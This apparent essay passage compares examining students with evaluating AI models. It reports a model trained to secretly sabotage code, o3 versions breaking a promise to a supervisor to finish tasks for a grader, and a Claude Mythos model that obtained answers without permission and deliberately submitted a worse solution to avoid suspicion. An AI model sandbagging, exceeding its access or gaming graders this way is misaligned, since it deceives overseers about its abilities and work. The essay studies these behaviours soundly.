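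In these experiments, researchers could change one detail and ask the same model the question again, and the model would have no memory of its first answer. No examiner of people can do this. A student who says she would have used the mean if there had been no outliers can't go back and do the project without them. An examiner of a machine can often test the changed case, and should trust the result over the machine's explanation.

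Researchers can also look inside a model for things its answers leave out. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes Anthropic's work on what it calls the J-Space. When the company told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, "bridge" and "California" appeared in the J-Space. In a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to sabotage code, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared there at the start of ordinary coding responses. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, although people still have to interpret the words.

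### Candidates trained to please the examiner

Suppose a history student learns that Dr Jones gives high marks to anyone who mentions rival historians. She may mention them because they matter to her argument, or only because Jones likes it. As long as Jones is right about when they matter, the student's answers will be the same either way.

Developers face this problem when they train models by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model looks just like one that does what its developers intend.

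To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The later version's wider gap suggests that further training made the model more sensitive to its grader. Neither version had safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

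A university can deal with a coached student fairly simply by bringing in an examiner whose preferences she doesn't know. That works less well with a model that can recognize a test. A capable model might spot a preference stated in its instructions and work out what the researchers want to see, and Højmark and colleagues show examples of models doing so. This is partly why they changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

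A reward-seeking candidate may still know the subject, since pleasing a grader who knows it generally requires knowing it too. But if the grader can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both equally. An examiner who knows the subject only roughly can't tell them apart either.

A bad answer can mislead as well. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Turing had imagined a machine making mistakes on purpose to pass as human, whereas this model made them to avoid suspicion. An examiner who judged the model's knowledge by these flaws would have underestimated it.

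### When someone can check the output directly

A user who needs only a correct result can sometimes check the result instead of questioning the author. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language so that a small program can confirm that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem is true even if the author, human or language model, could not pass a viva on it.

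People can check some results themselves. Zhang mentions that in May 2026 OpenAI reported a counterexample, found by one of its models, to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nine outside mathematicians helped verify it by examining the construction, without needing to test whether the model understood it.

Even when a machine has checked a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. A mistake in the statement can restrict a theorem to numbers that don't exist, which makes the theorem worthless even if the proof is flawless. The check also can't show whether the author could explain why the theorem is true, or would notice if a small change made it false. These abilities matter for a student because her degree is a claim about her, not about the proof. They matter for a model when people plan to rely on its later work without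 checking it.

Many checks are partial. Automatic tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and some students at Bar-Ilan whose programs did well on these tests explained their code badly. Other outputs are impossible to check in time. The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example may not find out whether the diagnosis was right until after she has treated the patient. She can question the model, but a fluent defence of the diagnosis should reassure her only a little. She would do better to ask which test result would rule the diagnosis out, confirm with a reliable source that it would, and order the test.
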